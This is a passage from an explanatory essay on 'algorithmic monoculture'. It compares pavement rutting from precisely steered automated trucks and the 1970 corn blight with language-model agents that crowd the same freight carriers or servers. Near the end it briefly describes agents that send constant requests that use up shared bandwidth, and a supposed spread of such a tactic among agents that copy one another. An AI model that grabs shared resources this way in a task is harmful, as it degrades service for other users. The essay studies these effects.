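Supervisors would find it hard to recognise such a case from prices alone. Khandani and Lo needed trading records to link the 2007 losses to a common sale, and they still could not identify the sellers. To separate the effect of similar models from ordinary crowding, a supervisor would also need to know which firms used which model, what information it had received and how much each firm had borrowed.

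## Road wear when every truck follows the same line

Trucks that follow the same line can wear out the same strip of asphalt even if one passes at noon and another at midnight, because the damage builds up until someone repairs it. Investors, by contrast, do the most harm to a market when they sell within hours of one another.

Asphalt mostly fails by rutting or fatigue cracking. In rutting, every heavy wheel leaves a tiny permanent dent in the asphalt and the layers below, and over the years the dents add up to a groove along the wheel path. In fatigue cracking, each wheel bends the asphalt and stretches its underside. After millions of passes, cracks form there and spread up to the surface.

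Engineers often estimate fatigue with Miner's rule. If a spot can take N passes at a given strain (the proportion by which the asphalt stretches), each such pass uses up 1/N of its life. After n₁ passes at one strain, n₂ at another and so on, the damage is

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

*Automated Trucks' Impact on Pavement Fatigue Damage* (Yeganeh, Vandoren and Pirdavani, 2024) uses a standard American formula in which N, the number of passes the asphalt can take, is proportional to ε^(−3.95), where ε is the strain. Halving the strain therefore lets the asphalt take about 15 times as many passes. A wheel that passes well to one side of a spot strains it less, so it does very little damage there.

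### Why inexact steering helps a road

Lateral wander is the side-to-side spread of wheel paths within a lane. Human drivers aim for roughly the middle of the lane but drift to either side. Pavement designers in the United States usually assume that the positions of human-driven trucks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 cm.

If the standard deviation of the wander is σ centimetres, the busiest centimetre of the lane receives about 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.4/σ, of all passes, counting each pass by the centre of its wheels. Halving σ doubles this share. It is 1.6% when σ = 25, 5.3% when σ = 7.5, and 13% when σ = 3.

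Wander delays repairs by spreading the damage across the lane. A road needs repair once its worst strip fails, even if the asphalt on either side is almost as good as new. Wander does not reduce the total damage, since under Miner's rule a truck does the same amount wherever it drives in the lane, provided the road is equally strong across its width. Engineers call traffic with little wander channelised. It leaves most of the lane unused, much as agents that all choose server A leave server B idle.

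### What the Texas study measured and what it simulated

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Lateral Wandering of Automated Vehicles to Improve Roadway Safety*, measured how precisely an automated vehicle keeps to its lane. They repeatedly drove one Texas A&M University test vehicle along a straight, clearly marked mile of road at 20 mph. The standard deviation of its position in the lane ranged from 3 to 7.5 cm. They took the figure for human drivers, 25 cm, from the design literature. Their finding that automated vehicles wander at least three times less therefore rests on one vehicle on a test track and a general assumption about people.

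The study's findings about the life of the road all came from simulation. The team used design software to model a typical highway near Austin, Texas, with 20 cm of asphalt and the equivalent of 30 million standard axle loads over 20 years. They gave automated trucks a wander of 7.5 cm, the widest they had measured. They also tried a uniform pattern, in which trucks use every position equally often within a band 105 cm wide, all the room a truck 2.55 m wide has in a 3.6 m lane.

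| Pattern | Passes on the busiest centimetre, per million trucks | Months until cracks cover half the wheel path | Months until ruts are 7.5 mm deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, wander of 25 cm | 16,000 | 228 | 157 |
| Automated, wander of 7.5 cm | 53,000 | 178 | 96 |
| Automated, uniform over 105 cm | 9,500 | 265 | 194 |

With narrow wander, fatigue life was 22% shorter than with human drivers, which the Texas A&M Transportation Institute rounds to 20% in its summary. Ruts were 30% deeper and reached the 7.5 mm limit 39% sooner. The two rut figures are consistent because rut depth in asphalt grows roughly with the square root of the number of passes, so a rut that is always 30% deeper reaches any given depth about 40% sooner.

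Narrow wander more than triples the passes on the busiest centimetre but shortens fatigue life by only about a fifth, because truck tyres are wide. A pair of twin tyres is about half a metre across, so even a truck that wanders often loads the middle of the wheel path. A short formula describes this. Suppose the damage from one pass falls off to either side as a bell curve with standard deviation c. If the trucks wander with standard deviation σ, average damage per pass at the worst spot is

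c/√(c² + σ²)

times what it would be without wander. Setting c to 29 cm reproduces the 22% loss. With the same c, the uniform pattern should lengthen fatigue life by 18% compared with human drivers, close to the 16% in the full simulation. Perfect lane-keeping would shorten life by 24%, hardly more than a wander of 7.5 cm does. A road therefore loses nearly all the benefit of wander well before steering becomes perfect.

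The best physical evidence comes from an experiment at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, described in an appendix. A machine rolled a loaded truck wheel over a test lane, either with a human-like side-to-side spread or within a band of about 10 cm. After the same total load, the ruts from the narrow band were 57% deeper. The wheel moved at only 4 mph over asphalt heated to 40°C, and asphalt is softer when it is hot and the load is slow. The experiment confirms on real asphalt that a narrow path makes deeper ruts, but the size of the difference may not carry over to highways.

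Narrow ruts are also more dangerous than wide ones of the same depth. Roads slope to one side so that rain runs off, and a wide rut drains better than a narrow one. Zhou and colleagues estimate the depth of standing water as the rut's depth minus half its width times the slope. For a rut 7.5 mm deep on a slope of 1.5%, this gives 0.75 mm of water if the rut is 90 cm wide, as under human drivers, and 3 mm if it is 60 cm wide. According to their formulas, tyres start to lose contact with the road at 103 km/h in the wider rut and at 77 km/h in the narrower one. Human drivers in the lane face this risk too, although their own driving would have worn the road more evenly.

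### Zero, human-like and uniform wander

Finite-element models, which divide the road into small blocks and calculate the strain in each, support the finding that uniform wander damages a road less than narrow wander. *Influence of class A40 autonomous truck on rutting and fatigue cracking* (2023) found that fatigue life was 1.45 times as long with uniform wander as with none. The Texas figures imply a similar ratio of 1.49 between uniform and narrow wander. *Pavement Sustainability Implications of Different Lateral Wander Modes for Autonomous Trucks* (Fahad, Koren and Nagy, 2023) estimated that uniform wander would cut a road's carbon dioxide emissions over 30 years by 20% compared with zero wander, because traffic that keeps to one line causes early fatigue damage. Comparisons of these two patterns cannot establish whether automated trucks would damage a road more than trucks driven by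 people.

*Finite Element Modeling of Different Autonomous Truck Combinations* (2026), from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, also includes human-like wander. It simulated four kinds of truck with three kinds of tyre. Uniform wander did the least damage and zero wander the most, with human-like wander in between. The sizes of these differences are less reliable. In the abstract, a 28% cut in fatigue damage comes from uniform wander, but in the list of findings a 28% cut comes from a change of tyres. Elsewhere the paper gives the reduction from uniform wander, compared with channelised traffic, as 48% and then as 48% to 72%.

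The paper's comparison with human drivers also depends on a coarse approximation. It assumes that people wander by only 15 cm and that the uniform pattern covers a 40 cm band. The busiest centimetre would then receive almost the same share of passes in both cases, 2.7% for human drivers and 2.5% for the uniform pattern. But the model simulated only three positions, 20 cm apart, which puts about half of the human passes on the middle position and a third of the uniform ones. Much of the uniform pattern's advantage over human drivers may therefore come from the choice of positions.

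The estimated effect of automated trucks on road wear depends on how much human drivers are assumed to wander. In the bell-curve formula, perfect lane-keeping shortens fatigue life by 11% if human drivers wander by 15 cm and by 24% if they wander by 25 cm. Yeganeh and colleagues used field measurements of 24 cm in lanes 3 m wide and 29 cm in lanes 3.5 m wide. They simulated 864 combinations of wander, lane width, road structure and share of automated trucks, and the effect of automated trucks ranged from a 7% reduction in fatigue damage to a 279% increase. Thicker and stiffer layers lessened the harm because they spread each wheel's load more widely.

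A uniform pattern can be worse than human driving if the lane is narrow. In a 3.5 m lane, Yeganeh and colleagues' truck has 91 cm to move in, and using all of it evenly puts 1.1% of passes on the busiest centimetre, compared with 1.4% for human drivers. In a 3 m lane the truck has only 41 cm, and the share rises to 2.4%, compared with 1.7% for human drivers, whose spread is wide enough that some trucks must cross the lane markings. Narrower lanes would therefore take away room that automated trucks need to spread their wear. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping lanes at least as wide as they are now, although some researchers have suggested narrowing them for automated trucks, whose precise steering would let road agencies save on construction.

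### Why channelised platoons can still cut costs

A project for the Illinois Department of Transportation seems to contradict all this. In *Truck Platooning on Flexible Pavements in Illinois*, Al-Qadi, Okte and colleagues (2021) studied platoons, groups of trucks that follow one another closely under automatic control. They report that channelised platoons could cut costs over 45 years by 28% compared with human-driven trucks, and an optimised arrangement by 48%.

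In their simulations, channelised traffic nevertheless damaged the road more than human drivers did. In an example with 500 trucks a day, ten years of channelised traffic caused 60% more cracking and 25% deeper ruts. The savings come from fuel, because a truck that closely follows another meets less air resistance. The cost calculation assumes platoons of six trucks 6 metres apart.

Al-Qadi and colleagues' cost tables show how the savings arise. These are the costs for one mile of lane with thick asphalt and 5,000 trucks a day, if the road agency resurfaces it every ten years whatever its condition:

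| Millions of dollars, at 2020 prices | Human drivers | Channelised platoons | Optimised platoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and resurfacing | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Extra fuel because the road gets rougher | 3.04 | 3.57 | 2.59 |
| Fuel saved by following closely | 0 | −1.37 | −1.37 |
| Total | 3.78 | 2.94 | 1.96 |

The optimised platoons cost 48% less than human drivers, as reported, but the channelised ones cost 22% less, not the published 28%. Dividing the saving by the platoons' own cost instead of the human drivers' cost gives a result close to 28%, though Al-Qadi and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their figure.

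Without the fuel saved by following closely, channelised platoons would cost 14% more than human drivers, and optimised platoons would cost 12% less. Al-Qadi and colleagues warn that the rougher surface under channelised traffic could increase fuel consumption by 15%. That figure seems to refer to the extra fuel in the table, which is 17% higher than under human drivers, rather than to the trucks' total fuel consumption. The platoons save money because the trucks drive close together, and they would save money on any line across the lane.

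The optimised arrangement keeps the trucks in each platoon directly behind one another but sends different platoons along different lines. About a third of the platoons drive about 43 cm to the left of centre, another third drive equally far to the right, and the rest use three lines in between. Three lines worked about as well as five or seven. On a road with thin, weak asphalt, five years of traffic cracked about 0.6% of the lane when platoons were spread over three lines, 1.2% with human drivers and 2.0% when platoons all followed the same line.

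The result also depends on when the agency repairs the road. In another scenario, it resurfaced a similar road only when the ruts became too deep. Over 45 years this happened three times with channelised platoons, once with human drivers and never with optimised platoons. But a road that is never resurfaced still gets rougher with age, and trucks burn more fuel on it, so optimised platoons cost slightly more than channelised ones ($3.80 million compared with $3.68 million). Human drivers cost the most, at $4.60 million. Spreading the trucks out reduces rutting, but it reduces total cost compared with channelised platoons only if the agency also resurfaces the road often enough to keep it smooth.

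Al-Qadi and colleagues advise against channelised platoons, in which every truck follows the same line, and want road agencies to allow platoons only once an optimised arrangement is in place. However, they did not assess safety. Trucks that regularly drive near the edge of a lane may disturb traffic in the next one, and the edge of a road is usually weaker than the middle.

### Timing, volume and a shared line

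Al-Qadi and colleagues found that how closely trucks follow one another in time has little effect on the road. In their model, the strain at the bottom of the asphalt had almost fully disappeared by the time the next truck arrived, 3 metres or about a tenth of a second later. They caution that a more realistic model of permanent deformation might give a different result. *Finite Element Modeling of Different Autonomous Truck Combinations* puts the time for 95% recovery at 2 to 5 seconds, which would mean gaps of 50 to 125 metres at 90 km/h. Laboratory tests also suggest that small cracks can heal over several hours without load. Timing may therefore have some effect, but trucks that pass hours apart on the same line will still make a rut.

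Random sideways offsets would help the road by spreading the wear, just as random delays help a server by spreading out retries from many clients. Delaying some of the trucks would do little. Identical trucks running identical software can still spread their wear if each draws its own position or receives one from a planner. Yeganeh and colleagues distinguish between trucks that each vary their position as they drive and trucks in a platoon that each hold a different fixed offset, which requires them to communicate. Wenlu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Method for the Impacts of Truck Platoons Lateral Control*, also found that uniform offsets within platoons caused less structural damage.

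Traffic volume also affects road wear, and the Texas simulation allows a rough comparison between its effect and that of wander. Under Miner's rule, a road's fatigue life is inversely proportional to the number of trucks if traffic is steady. Switching from human drivers to narrow automated wander therefore had about the same effect on fatigue as adding 28% more human-driven trucks, while switching to uniform wander had about the same effect as removing 14% of them. The number and weight of automated trucks were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the rule they used to choose a line.

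The harm to a road grows roughly in proportion to the share of identical vehicles, because each truck adds its own damage whatever the others do, whereas the extra variance on a server grows with the square of that share. If half the trucks are automated with a wander of 7.5 cm and half have human drivers, the bell-curve formula gives a fatigue life 12% shorter than with human drivers alone, compared with 22% shorter if all the trucks are automated. The road wears out early even if the trucks' small steering errors are completely independent, because the trucks all steer toward the same line.

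Trucks bought from several companies would still wear the same strip of road, even if each company wrote its own software. Zhou and colleagues describe various lane-keeping methods, some using cameras and some using satellite positioning, but nearly all are designed to keep the vehicle as close to the centre of the lane as possible. A trucking company has little reason to change this goal on its own, because most of the benefit would go to the road agency and other drivers. Zhou and colleagues suggest working with manufacturers or setting a common policy for all automated vehicles.

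### How little road data there is from driverless trucks

None of these studies measured a driverless truck in commercial service. Huang, Cai and Birgisson (2023), in *Performance impact of autonomous trucks on flexible pavements*, found that driverless trucks could shorten the life of roads in Texas, but acknowledged that some of the trucks' characteristics were still unknown. They designed their method so that researchers could add new data later.

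Few driverless trucks are in service so far. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that trucks from the American company Aurora had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026. If they had driven all those miles on one 200-mile route, they would have passed each point about 2,200 times, less than half the number of passes Al-Qadi and colleagues assume for a single day on a busy road. That is too few passes to produce a visible difference in wear.

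That could change within a few years. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. In August, Aurora and another company, Kodiak, received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Researchers could measure the trucks' wander now, without waiting for ruts to appear. They could do so at highway speed, on bends and in crosswinds, and check whether loaded trucks keep to their line as closely as the test vehicle in Texas did.

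## Crop disease in genetically uniform fields

Unlike road wear, which adds up one truck at a time, a crop disease can multiply because each infected plant can infect others. Writers who warn about algorithmic monoculture often have such a disease in mind, although Hedden and Raghavan think the comparison with farming is too hasty. In the best-known example, the southern corn leaf blight of 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US corn (maize) crop. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1 billion, or at least $6 billion in 2015 prices.

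### How most American corn came to share one trait

A corn plant has pollen on the tassel at its top and grain on the ears lower down, so it can fertilise itself. To produce hybrids, which are crosses between two inbred lines, seed firms have to make sure that the mother plants receive pollen only from the other line. For decades they paid workers to pull the tassels off the mother plants by hand.

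By the 1960s, firms had found a cheaper method in Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T-cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. Mothers with T-cytoplasm produced no working pollen, so nobody had to remove their tassels. A gene from the father restored fertility in the seed that farmers planted. Shike's *When the Corn Died* explains that the Texas type became popular over other sources of male sterility because it did not break down in hot weather. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* reports that 85% to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 carried it.

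These plants could still differ in most other ways. To give an existing line T-cytoplasm, a breeder crosses a T-cytoplasm mother with a father from that line, then repeatedly crosses the daughters of each generation with the same line. Each cross halves what remains of the first mother's nuclear genes, so after six crosses less than 2% is left on average. The cytoplasm passes down unchanged. Firms that did this with different lines sold different hybrids with the same T-cytoplasm.

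In the spring of 1970, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, wrote in a statement quoted by Shike that the many inbred lines in use made American hybrids genetically varied, but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". The variety in the nucleus was also limited. Hybrids made from just six inbred lines covered at least 71% of corn land in 1969, according to the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*.

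### A toxin that needed one protein

The fungus was an old and minor problem in the United States until a new form, race T, appeared. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* explains that race T produces a poison, T-toxin, which the older and far milder race O does not. The toxin acts on mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Only T-cytoplasm corn has a mitochondrial protein that binds the toxin, and together the protein and toxin open pores in the mitochondria's inner membrane.

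Biologists think the same protein causes the male sterility. If so, the seed firms could not have bred out the weakness of T-cytoplasm without losing its benefit, because one gene was responsible for both. The protein also makes corn sensitive to the toxin of a second fungus, which causes yellow leaf blight, and to methomyl, a commercial insecticide.

Yellow leaf blight was an early clue. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), a plant scientist recalls walking through fields where the mother plants were badly blighted and the fathers beside them were almost healthy. The scientist and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The plants with T-cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

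*Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reprinted chapter from a 1985 book critical of the seed industry, describes an even earlier warning. In two reports, published in 1962 and 1965, Philippine plant breeders said the fungus had badly damaged hybrids with T-cytoplasm. Donald Duvick of the seed company Pioneer replied that nobody in the United States had noticed a difference between these hybrids and others, and suggested that growing conditions in the Philippines might explain it. Hooker tested the same inbred lines in Illinois in 1963 and found no difference either, but those tests did not use race T.

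The American tests missed the weakness because they did not expose the plants to the right fungus. Hooker would have found it in a single T-cytoplasm plant exposed to that fungus, so testing plants one at a time was not the problem. Similarly, a test of GPT-5.4 mini in the two-road game would miss the pile-up if it left out the warning message.

### The season of 1970

Observers first reported the disease that year in February, near Belle Glade in southern Florida. By 18 June it covered all of Florida, southern Alabama and most of Mississippi, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Wind carried the spores north in warm, wet weather. According to Doyle, the fungus could produce a new generation every ten days and sometimes killed a whole stand of corn in that time.

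In July, forecasters expected an average of 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December the estimate had fallen 14% to 71.7. Pataky, another University of Illinois plant pathologist, puts the fall from the previous year's average at 16% and attributes most of it to the blight. Bauer reports that the total crop was about 700 million bushels below the original forecast of 4.8 billion, though drought caused some of the shortfall. Other figures are harder to reconcile. Doyle gives both the usual 15% and a loss of 1.02 billion bushels, which would be more than a fifth of that forecast. Shike writes that the blight "ravaged" a quarter of the crop, which may include fields that were damaged but not lost.

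The damage was also uneven. *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with the yield expected from earlier and later years. Yields were far below expectation in the southeast but stable or above it in the north and west. Dry weather had held the fungus back in the western Corn Belt, where farmers had also planted corn with the same cytoplasm.

Some people doubt that the blight deserves its reputation. *Blight is right* (2012) quotes a researcher who once showed an audience about 70 years of annual changes in American corn yields, without the dates, and found that nobody could pick out the blight year. The post repeats the test and agrees that 1970 does not look extraordinary, but still blames genetic uniformity for the epidemic. The epidemic could have been severe without standing out in the national figures, because good harvests in the north partly offset disastrous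 ones in southern states such as Georgia, and drought can lower the national average as much as disease does.

The country could also absorb the loss. It had surplus corn from earlier years and other grains to feed livestock, so shoppers hardly noticed. Doyle cites the biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, who thought a failure on this scale would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

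### How seed supply recovered

A solution existed from the start, because corn with normal cytoplasm resisted race T. Terry Williams, a Pioneer scientist, had given his father enough seed of a new hybrid without T-cytoplasm to plant 15 acres in Indiana. The field stood out so much that farmers drove from all over to ask what his father had done differently. Such seed was scarce, so firms grew extra over the winter in places such as Hawaii, Mexico and Argentina, and went back to pulling tassels by hand.

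Doyle reports that by spring 1971 there was enough new resistant seed for only about 23% of the crop, while Shike puts resistant and partially resistant seed together at about half. Firms sent much of the resistant seed to the South to block the fungus's route north and sold susceptible seed in the drier and cooler states. In the Midwest they sold blends that were supposed to be half resistant. One company, Funk Brothers, had returned to an older kind of hybrid in 1968, so it had resistant seed when its rivals did not, and it raised its prices by 17%.

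The fungus survived the winter and spread widely in 1971, but it did little harm. Bauer attributes this mostly to the weather. Farmers planted early in a warm, dry spring, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August then slowed the disease until most of the corn was nearly mature. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone.

### When an infection spreads

A crop disease becomes an epidemic if each infected plant infects more than one other on average, and dies out if it infects fewer than one. If an infected plant infects R others when every plant is susceptible, it infects s × R others when only a share s is susceptible and spores land at random, because the rest of the spores land on plants they cannot harm. The threshold for an epidemic is therefore s = 1/R.

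Suppose R is 4. The table starts with one infected plant and follows the disease for ten generations, which would take the corn fungus about 100 days. It leaves out the slowdown that occurs when healthy plants start to run out.

| Susceptible plants | Plants infected by each infected plant | New infections in the tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | about 1,000,000 |
| 77% | 3.1 | about 77,000 |
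| 50% | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.8 | usually none |

The threshold here is 25% susceptible plants. At 30% the disease spreads slowly, and at 20% it dies out after infecting an average of five plants, including the first. The resistant plants protect the susceptible ones by standing between them and catching spores.

The second row roughly matches 1971 if Doyle's 23% is right. Replacing less than a quarter of the seed cuts infections in the tenth generation by more than nine-tenths, but the disease is still far above the threshold. Weather also changes R. If cool, dry conditions lowered R from 4 to 1.2, the disease would still grow slowly in a fully susceptible crop, but it would shrink in a crop with 77% susceptible plants, since 0.77 × 1.2 is about 0.92. These values of R are invented, but they illustrate how a partial change of seed and a cool, dry summer could together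 stop an epidemic when neither would be enough alone.

The formula also assumes that plants are well mixed. If a district grows susceptible corn in some fields and resistant corn in others, many spores from an infected plant land on susceptible plants in the same field. R stays close to 4 inside that field, even if the district's average is lower. The number of varieties on sale is therefore a poor measure of how well a region is protected.

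### Mixtures in the field

In *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations*, Sumner and Littrell tested mixtures against the corn blight by planting blends of T-cytoplasm and normal corn in Georgia in 1971. Yield losses were directly proportional to the percentage of T-cytoplasm plants. If a fully susceptible plot lost 40%, for example, a half-and-half blend would lose 20%. This suggests that resistant neighbours did not protect the susceptible plants. One possible reason is that small plots receive many spores from outside, which mixing plants within a plot cannot stop.

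The largest success came from rice in Yunnan Province, China, where the cool, wet climate suits rice blast, another fungal disease. Farmers there grew glutinous (sticky) rice, which sold for a high price but was so susceptible that they sprayed it with fungicide three to eight times a season. Zhu and colleagues persuaded farmers to plant mixtures in every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, as reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000). The farmers planted the glutinous rice between resistant hybrid rice, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute. The researchers kept control plots with a single variety.

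Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in the control plots, and those varieties yielded 89% more. By the end of the two years, farmers had stopped using fungicides, according to ECHO, an agricultural charity. Planting mixtures across whole townships probably mattered, because fewer spores then blew in from neighbouring fields. It may also have made the measured effect smaller than the true one, since the control plots stood among mixed fields and so received fewer spores than they would have in a district of uniform fields.

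The 89% figure applies only to the susceptible rice. The taller glutinous plants may also have yielded more because they caught more light among shorter neighbours. ECHO notes that some combinations the researchers tried did not control blast. A mixture works only if the second variety resists the disease that threatens the first.

Across crops and places, the average benefit is far smaller. Reiss and Drinkwater (2018), in *Cultivar mixtures*, combined 91 studies and found that mixtures yielded 2.2% more than the same varieties grown separately. The advantage was larger under disease pressure. The National Research Council had earlier concluded, similarly, that mixtures yield at least as much as their components and that their yields usually vary less when conditions change. A farmer who plants a mixture in an ordinary year should therefore expect a small gain. Gains like those in Yunnan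 can occur when a severe disease meets a very susceptible crop.

Variety also fails to protect plants that all share the same weakness. The American chestnut was a genetically diverse wild species, but a single imported fungus virtually wiped it out. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual. It defines a crop as vulnerable if its plants share the trait that makes them susceptible, however much they differ otherwise. The hybrids of 1970 fit this definition well.

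### Why farmers still plant uniform crops

Mixtures rarely reduce yield, but they cause problems during and after harvest, which is mostly why more farmers don't use them. In Yunnan, farmers cut rice by hand and could easily separate the two kinds of grain, whereas a combine harvester takes everything at once and works best when the whole field ripens together. Processors also want grain with the same properties in every batch, which is a particular obstacle for wheat. According to the Pesticide Action Network, some farmers in the American Pacific Northwest get around this by mixing only wheats that they can harvest and sell together.

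Breeders also have reasons to keep to related plants. Crossing two proven lines is more likely to produce a good variety than crossing in an exotic line, which brings many unwanted genes along with the useful one. When Duvick surveyed American corn breeders in 1981, 64% doubted that genetic vulnerability was a serious concern and 5% thought it was a major problem. They trusted their reserves of other lines and their ability to replace a failed variety quickly, as the industry had done by 1972.

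This confidence can make farmers slow to act on a good warning. In 1977 the researcher Adams scored American dry beans by how similar the plants in each region were and how much land they covered, and found that pinto beans faced the highest risk of an epidemic. Rust, a fungal disease, struck in 1981 and 1982 and cut pinto yields by 25% to 50% in the region of Colorado and Wyoming, the two states at greatest risk. Most pinto farmers had kept growing susceptible varieties until then, and years later these varieties still covered 40% of the pinto land in Colorado and neighbouring areas. This is only one successful forecast, but it suggests that people can measure shared vulnerability before it does harm.

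Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) argue in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* that the seed firms of the 1960s were mainly unlucky rather than careless. In their view, a technology that made seed production more efficient happened to meet a new and exceptionally well-adapted fungus, and the epidemic lasted a single year. They agree that the prevalence of T-cytoplasm made the epidemic possible, so they dispute the blame more than the cause. Their argument is a fair caution against hindsight, but bad luck doesn't explain the size of the loss. If only a tenth of the crop had carried T-cytoplasm, Race T would have been just as new but would have had far fewer plants to attack.

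### Shared weakness, contagion and overload

Crop disease is a poor model for an overloaded server. Race T would have killed a T-cytoplasm plant even if it grew alone, whereas an agent's request does harm only when total demand exceeds capacity. Adding server capacity can solve that problem, but enlarging a field only gives the fungus more plants to infect. Requests can also pile up without any agent influencing another.

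The robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan comes somewhat closer. If press accounts are right, one trigger reached every car with the same safety rule, but no car passed the fault to another. The equivalent in crops would be spraying the toxin over the whole Corn Belt in one evening. Mixing in cars resistant to the trigger would have reduced the number of stopped cars in proportion, as in the Georgia corn plots, but would not have protected the others.

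The hybrids of 1970 are a better comparison for products that look different but share a part. A dozen companies may sell agents with different names and instructions that all run on the same model. Whether buying models from several vendors would remove the shared weakness is a separate question. A fungus can also evolve to attack the most common plant, so a variety becomes a better target as it becomes more popular. People who look for flaws in AI systems have a similar reason to study the most popular model, but a server with limited capacity does not adapt to its users this way.

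Behaviour can also spread by contagion among agents that observe one another. The groups that Ganesh and colleagues studied converged partly because their agents saw one another's assessments between rounds.

A habit that spreads by observation also has a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with a habit has a 40% chance of passing it to each agent that watches it. With two agents watching, it would pass the habit to 0.8 of them on average, and the habit would die out. With three, it would pass it to 1.2, and the habit would spread. Contagion therefore depends on how many agents can watch each other as well as on how alike they are.

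A copied habit adds load only if it uses up a shared resource, as the constant requests in Anthropic's bandwidth experiment did. If one agent found that such a tactic worked and the others learned it by watching, demand would grow as the habit spread from agent to agent like an infection. This could happen even among agents that started with different habits.

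## What lowers the load: varied models, private randomness, or changes to the resource

Planting two rice varieties together in Yunnan protected the crop because one variety resisted the fungus that attacked the other. Similarly, a mixture of AI models can spread demand only if the models prefer different options. Otherwise, something else, such as private randomness, has to make the agents behave differently, or the owner of the resource has to change what they see, pay or receive.

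### Varied models in a freight market

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market in which 50 companies, each represented by a language model agent, ship goods with 20 trucking carriers. Every day for 30 days, each agent has one load to send. It reads a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings and sizes, then ranks its top three. The highest-ranked carrier with room takes the load. If all three are full, the load stays behind and the company bears a cost for the delay. Together, the carriers can handle 1.3 times the expected demand, so nearly every load could travel if the agents spread out.

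On the first day, many of them chose the same carrier instead. In the standard version, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. In one market tested under several conditions, it received up to 38, or 76%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash all had the same favourite there, the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. The agents had not seen one another's choices, but they had read similar lists and reached the same sensible conclusion.

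Splitting the companies almost evenly among the three models had no clear effect. By the last five days, the three most popular carriers received 41% of first choices in the mixed markets and 46% in markets that used only GPT. If agents had chosen at random, the share would have been 18%. With only five mixed runs, the difference between the mixed and GPT-only markets could be due to chance.

When every agent in a market ran on the same model, the top three carriers' share was 51% with Gemini but only 25% to 31% with Claude. The average for the three models on their own was about 41%, the same as for the mixture. If the models had preferred different carriers, the mixture should have been less concentrated than that average. The least crowded market was one in which every agent ran on Claude, so choosing the right single model reduced crowding more than mixing did.

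Ezaki and colleagues caution that this is a weak test of variety. All 50 agents had the same prompt apart from a stated priority, such as cost or reliability, whereas real companies would give their agents different instructions, contracts and tools. Some variety clearly matters, because carriers served about 90% of loads with the language models but only 23% when the researchers replaced them with 50 copies of one fixed scoring formula.

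Mixing models also means that some users have to accept a model that is less accurate or more expensive than their first choice, and that a company running several models has to test and maintain each one. No single user can expect to reduce the crowding much by switching.

### When variety makes overload more likely

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that variety can even increase overload if the resource is scarce. Groups of seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on six small language models from three families, all far less capable than current commercial models. Each model read how many agents had made requests in recent rounds, and a program used the model's output to calculate the chance that demand would fit within capacity in the next round.

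A setting between 0 and 1 determined how the agent used this forecast. At 1, the agent made a request with the forecast probability, and at 0 it did the opposite. In the versions with learning, agents adjusted their settings over time.

Johnson compared these groups with agents that each made a request at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents. Varied groups of learning agents overloaded the resource more often than the random agents when the capacity was three or less. When it was four or more, the varied groups overloaded the resource less often, and in the best cases almost never.

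The crossover follows from the sizes of the groups the agents form. When the agents could also sense one another's groups, they typically sorted themselves into three that followed the forecast, three that opposed it and one in between. Suppose that one group of three makes requests in each round and the seventh agent tosses a fair coin. Demand is then always three or four, so a resource with room for two is overloaded in every round and one with room for four is never overloaded. The coin-tossers overload the resource in 26% to 36% of rounds whatever its capacity. The varied group therefore goes from much worse than coin tosses to much better as capacity passes the size of its subgroups, which is about half the population. Johnson also found the crossover at about half the population with 11 and 15 agents.

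Johnson concludes that model diversity makes overload worse under scarcity, but the experiment doesn't show that identical models are safer. The agents that did best under scarcity were identical only in that each chose at random with the same probability, which the programmer had already set to the right value. When identical models learned from experience, they did worst of all under scarcity, because all seven could move together. The subgroups also formed around the settings, which Johnson had spread evenly from 0 to 1, rather than around model families, so it is hard to tell how much the differences between the models contributed.

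Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical, cheap software in the cars. This would be good advice if the software included the coin toss and someone kept its probability up to date. Otherwise, the cars might behave like the identical learners.

### What a better model is worth once rivals have it

Users might choose different models on their own if using a popular one put them at a disadvantage. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) works out when this happens in the minority game, where players on the less crowded of two sides win.

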